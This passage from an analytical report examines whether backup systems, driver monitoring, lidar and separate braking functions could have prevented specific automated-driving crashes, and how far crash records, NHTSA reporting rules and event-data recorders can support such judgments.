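Volvo's simulation is the best counterfactual evidence for any of these crashes, but it is probably too favourable to City Safety because Volvo assumed ideal sensors. Herzberg was not visible in footage from Uber's own forward camera until about two seconds before impact, half a second after the simulated system had identified her. A real camera might have needed longer, although she became visible in the footage 0.6 seconds before the simulated system began braking.

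The simulated results also exceed City Safety's stated limits. According to the NTSB, the system works for pedestrians and cyclists when the car is travelling at up to 43 mph, and can reduce its speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. The Volvo was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so slowing to below 10 mph would take a reduction of more than 33 mph. If City Safety had worked at that speed but reduced it by only 28 mph, the car could have hit Herzberg at about 15 mph, which would still have given her a much better chance of surviving.

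Physical tests support the general conclusion. A 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult in Euro NCAP's tests at speeds up to 37 mph. When Thatcham Research restaged the Tempe crash, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching City Safety off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the companies set priorities for cases in which both systems request emergency braking. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it kept City Safety on.

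In the combined design, either system can brake on its own, so a fault in Uber's tracker no longer disables both. The design also limits false alarms. In Volvo's simulation, City Safety acted only once Herzberg was within both its radar's range and its camera's view, so a stray radar reflection alone would not have stopped the car.

### People as the backup

Without City Safety, Uber's only backup was the operator. Until the autumn of 2017, the company put two people in each car, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person and installed a tablet to make logging simpler, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet.

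A second person might not have been able to warn the operator in time. A colleague who noticed Herzberg as the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, might have taken 1.5 seconds to call out, and the operator another 1.5 seconds to brake. That would have left 0.9 seconds, enough to slow the car but not to stop it. The colleague's presence would probably have helped more than a warning, because few people would stream a television show at work with a co-worker in the next seat. The operator's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on her previous lap along the same stretch of road.

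After the crash, Uber went back to having two people in each test car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera also reports the lapse to a supervisor, which deals with Uber's earlier failure to review its recordings.

People become worse backups as automation improves. Suppose a system misses one hazard in 1,000 and its driver fails to respond to 5 percent of those, so one hazard in 20,000 gets past both. Engineers then improve the system until it misses only one hazard in 10,000. If the driver, now seldom needed, fails to respond to half of those, one hazard in 20,000 still gets past both.

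Those numbers are invented, but research cited by the NTSB supports the effect, which the agency described as automation complacency after the Tempe crash. In a laboratory study cited in its report on the two Ford crashes, people watching short clips of driving missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 percent of the clips contained one. The NTSB had named driver inattention due to overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause of every Level 2 crash it investigated before those two.

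### Monitoring the driver

A driver monitor is meant to detect when the driver, who is the backup for the automation, isn't paying attention. Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes. The NTSB considered this better than measuring steering force alone, but found gaps in the monitoring that mattered in both crashes.

In San Antonio, the driver's glances at the road, none longer than 0.4 seconds, kept resetting the monitor's timer. The NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

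Euro NCAP sets a stricter test for its top ratings. A monitor must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at once, or for ten seconds in total within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks ahead for at least two seconds. Such a monitor would probably have warned the San Antonio driver again, but perhaps not in time. He needed about 3.2 seconds to react and stop, and his total may not have reached ten seconds until less time than that remained, depending on when he had last looked ahead for two seconds.

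The blind spot in Philadelphia came from the position of the camera, which sits on the steering column facing the driver and cannot detect a phone held between the top of the wheel and the windshield. Euro NCAP's test includes phones held near the top of the wheel. Even a monitor that passed that test might not have prevented the crash, because the driver was probably well over the legal alcohol limit and Ford had not designed its monitor to detect impairment.

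Both drivers had received warnings, the San Antonio driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact and the Philadelphia driver 26 seconds before. The warnings may have worked briefly, but they did not keep either driver attentive. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have driver monitors that add up short glances and can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It asked Ford to make the same improvements.

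### Which backups would have worked

For the driver-assistance crashes, the most promising addition is a sensor that does not share the weaknesses of cameras and radar. Lidar supplies its own light and measures the shape of a stopped car directly, so it can detect the car despite darkness and lack of movement. It would also need to be able to trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. Otherwise, a lidar detection in Philadelphia could have failed to trigger braking, as the radar detection did. None of these cars had lidar, so the judgments below concern a different and more expensive design.

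More sensors would have helped little in the Cruise and Waymo crashes, because the cars had usually detected the object already. They needed a backup for the software's decisions, such as a separate function that brakes for anything too close, whatever the main software predicts. Such a function would probably have prevented the crash with the articulated bus, since the bus's rear section stayed in view and the impact was at only 10 mph. It would have helped less with the pedestrian thrown in front of the Cruise car. Cruise's software could already brake for an unidentified object, but there was almost no time left to brake after she landed in the lane.

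| Crash or fault | Backup most likely to help | What decides the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Volvo's own braking system, left on | How soon a real camera would have recognised her | Probably caught, or a much slower impact |
| Williston, 2016, and Delray Beach, 2019 | Lidar able to brake alone | Many beams would pass under the trailer | Possibly caught |
| Culver City, 2018 | Lidar able to brake alone | A large truck at short range and moderate speed | Probably caught |
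| Mountain View, 2018 | Lidar able to brake alone | Whether it detected the barrier far enough away at 71 mph | Possibly caught |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | Lidar able to brake alone | Reliable detection at about 60 metres | Possibly caught; not by the camera, radar and driver |
| Arizona, 2023 | Radar or lidar | Glare affects neither much, but radar is weak at detecting a person standing still | Uncertain |
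| San Francisco, 2023: first contact | Separate braking for any object | Less than a second between her landing and contact | Probably not caught |
| San Francisco, 2023: pull-over | Remote staff | Whether the car had to wait for them before moving | Probably caught, with such a rule |
| Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023 | Separate braking based on the measured gap | The rear section stayed in view | Probably caught |
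| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Separate check before moving off | Whether it repeated the main software's mistake about the bus | Uncertain; not caught by more sensors |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | Separate braking based on measured position | How accurately the car had located the pickup's corner | Uncertain |

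## How far crash records can support such judgments

The judgments about the four methods rest on a small set of crashes and recalls, most of which became public because a car hit something or broke a traffic law. Such cases are poor evidence of how often any method works. They are more useful for judging whether a method could have exposed a particular fault, though hindsight, missing data and mistaken first reports make those judgments less reliable too.

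### The crashes that never happened

Suppose cars with automatic braking approach a stopped car 1,000 times and brake in time in 990 cases. Investigators then study the ten crashes and find that the braking failed in each. Someone who read only those investigations would think automatic braking never works. Testing's successes are also missing from crash records, because a company that finds a fault before release repairs it and usually publishes nothing.

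Correcting for this requires a denominator, such as miles driven or emergencies encountered. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the NTSB cites, Cicchino (2024) compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only functions such as automatic braking. The cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates, but they were from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. The NTSB also cites research in which automatic braking did reduce crashes, although it failed in both Ford crashes.

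The best-known figure for driverless cars comes from Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported that November. It found that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. A fair benchmark has to match the same streets and hours, and allow for minor injuries that people never report. Waymo also took its cars off freeways and flood-prone roads when it found faults there, so its miles leave out some of the conditions its cars handled worst. Even 270 million miles without a death would fall just short of showing a death rate below one per 100 million miles.

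The 82 percent figure does not show which method was responsible, because Waymo's cars combine testing, several kinds of sensor and limits on where they drive. An average can also hide a serious fault. Cruise itself estimated that the fault that led its car to pull over could contribute to roughly 3 to 27 collisions with a risk of serious injury over 270 million miles.

A single crash can still refute a claim about coverage. Ford's cars passed braking tests at 25 mph and then failed to brake for stopped cars at more than 70 mph. Whatever the fleet-wide crash rate, those tests are not evidence about braking at highway speeds.

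### Knowing which test to write

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Fischhoff (1975) gave participants an account of a historical conflict and told some of them that it had ended in a particular way. Those participants rated that ending as more likely than participants who were told no ending did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

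The same bias affects judgments about missing tests. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is an obvious scenario to test after the Tempe crash, but before the crash nothing distinguished it from thousands of others.

Relying on documents written before the crash, such as Uber's operator training or NHTSA's braking research, removes part of the hindsight bias. But anyone searching for them after the crash knows what to look for, and a company's files contain many warnings about hazards that never hurt anyone. If engineers have listed 500 hazards and can test only 50 of them properly, each has a one in ten chance of a proper test, unless the engineers have reason to rank it highly.

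A fairer check would be to give engineers only the design documents from before the crash, ask them to write tests, and count how many write one that exposes the fault. Many would probably write the fault injection test for Tempe, since they could think of it from the design documents alone.

Another driver's response to the same hazard sometimes provides a comparison that doesn't depend on hindsight. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford came upon the same stationary Honda, with no more warning than the Ford's driver had, and changed lanes in time. The NTSB used this as evidence that an attentive driver could at least have begun to avoid the Honda. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead also avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers, so the same argument is weaker there.

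### One crash, several causes

Analysts have drawn different conclusions from the same facts about Tempe. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Ladkin focused on the software's categories and the history it discarded, and another commentator blamed Uber's management of its safety drivers. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reanalysed the public investigation reports and sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural.

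Which remedy looks important depends on which cause is chosen. If the cause was the operator, the remedy is a better backup, but if it was Uber's weak safety management, none of the four methods addresses it directly.

These accounts are mostly compatible, because a crash can depend on several failures at once. Either an attentive operator or software that kept the pedestrian's history would probably have prevented this crash or made it less severe. We can therefore ask whether a formal check would have exposed the history rule without settling what the main cause was.

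The organisational accounts weaken the "probably caught" part of the verdict, because it assumes that Uber would have acted on a failed check even though its automated driving division had no safety department.

### What the cars recorded

In the Ford crashes, the larger problem is missing data. The Philadelphia car saved only two seconds of readings, and only for the lead vehicle. With a longer record covering every tracked object, investigators might know whether the radar had detected the Elantra earlier, and so whether a different rule for combining camera and radar data could have helped.

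Ford suggested that a loss of power kept the San Antonio module from saving data, but police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB could not explain the failure. Ford's separate wireless record of BlueCruise use ended five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and covered none of the Philadelphia trip. Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the modules. According to the NTSB, neither its staff nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on without that help.

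Ford recorded all this voluntarily. US rules for event data recorders, the crash recorders in nearly all new cars, do not require data on driver assistance. In December 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add driver-assistance data. Since 2022 the European Union has required new models to record the state of their accident-avoidance systems. According to the NTSB, these recordings cover the 30 seconds before a crash.

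After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data that cars with automated controls should record, and asked NHTSA to apply the definition to new cars. In 2020, the NTSB classed both agencies' responses as unacceptable. NHTSA later planned a first step towards a rule on recording this data, but dropped the plan in 2025.

In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record, at a minimum, whether their systems were available and on, what alerts they gave, and any system faults. It also asked that the cars notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after about a month.

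This minimum does not include the objects that a car detected. A manufacturer could meet it and still leave investigators unable to tell whether the sensors missed an obstacle or the software discounted it. The NTSB could not determine this in the Williston crash. Tesla's difficulty in searching its own records for poor-visibility crashes suggests that more data would not fully solve the problem.

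### What companies have to report

NHTSA's crash database covers far more crashes in much less detail. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies when the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash if it involved any of the following:

- a death
- someone going to hospital for treatment
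- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment
- a towed vehicle, but only if the company's own car had an automated driving system.

For cars with automated driving systems, companies must also file monthly reports on less serious crashes, including any with expected damage above $1,000. The database can therefore include a dented door on a driverless taxi but omit the same dent on a car with driver assistance, so the two crash totals are a poor basis for comparing their safety.

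Totals for different manufacturers are also hard to compare. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars may crash more often or use the system for more miles, but Tesla also finds out about more of its crashes. It learned through wireless data of 83 percent of the crashes it reported, whereas Ford's programmes for collecting such data did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The NTSB concluded that the database probably undercounts Level 2 crashes.

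Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential three parts of a report that anyone judging an assurance method needs: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes for which Tesla redacted all three fields. In October 2025, two Teslas with driver assistance on stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. The cars may have braked for a hazard that was not there, which would be a perception failure. They may instead have stopped as a safeguard because a driver had not responded to warnings. The public reports do not show which. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports more cases from similarly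 redacted records.

### The crash in Katy

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told police that he had been using the car's driver assistance. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) said the car was "using an automated driving feature" but that the feature's role was unclear. The Next Web's headline, *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home*, presented the use of Autopilot as fact.

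The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. The crash could easily have been classified as a perception failure, on the assumption that the system missed the end of the road and the house beyond it.

Less than four weeks later, the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gave a different account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, but data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. A Tesla executive had said the same in June, according to Shepardson's *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). The Associated Press, in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame.

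That is the most likely reading, but the investigation is still open. The preliminary findings do not show why the driver pressed the pedal, how long he held it down, or whether the car detected the house. The final report was due 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. The crash probably still counts as a Level 2 crash under NHTSA's order, which classifies crashes by whether the system was on shortly beforehand, not by whether it caused them.

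Investigators had corrected a similar story before, after a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in April 2021. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that police believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, but the NTSB found that both front seats were occupied. When the NTSB (2021) tested a similar car at the site, Autosteer was not available on that part of the road.

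Companies' own reports can also misidentify the type of system involved. NHTSA found that, under earlier versions of its reporting order, some companies had reported driver assistance systems as automated driving systems, and others had done the reverse.

The safest rule is to wait for recorded data before blaming perception. The accounts of the Tempe and Philadelphia crashes and the Cruise dragging incident draw on such data. The accounts of Waymo's recalls deserve less confidence because they rest largely on the company's own descriptions.

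### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how well they support the claim that another method would have changed the outcome of a crash.

| Evidence, strongest first | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged sensor data | Running a new monitor on the recordings from a crash | Stops matching reality once the car would have acted differently |
| Simulation with idealised sensors | Volvo's simulation of its own braking system in Tempe | Shows roughly the best the system could have done |
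| Reasoning from a published design rule | Uber's rule that a new label erased an object's history | Shows that a check would expose the rule, not that the car would then have stopped |
| Speculation | Lidar on the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia | Depends on equipment and software that the cars did not have |

There is no clear public example of the strongest kind of evidence for these crashes. Uber's software rerun may come close, depending on where its sensor data came from. The ranking also depends on the question. If the question is only whether a fault was discoverable, a published design rule can be better evidence than any simulation, because the fault can be seen in the rule's text.

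Official investigators also sometimes conclude more than their evidence supports. The NTSB wrote that if the Philadelphia car had been travelling at 45 mph, the new federal braking standard would have required it to avoid the Elantra completely, "thus preventing the two fatalities". But a car that passes the required test may not perform as well on a curve in the dark, with a person standing beside the stopped car ahead.

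The NTSB likewise concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what Ford's systems could handle, but it did not test whether current camera-and-radar systems can recognise a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Such a test is feasible, since Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol already has cars using adaptive cruise control approach a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph. Repeating this test at night with a 2022 Mach-E would show how far away it recognises a stopped car, and whether recognising one at 15 metres was typical or unusually bad.
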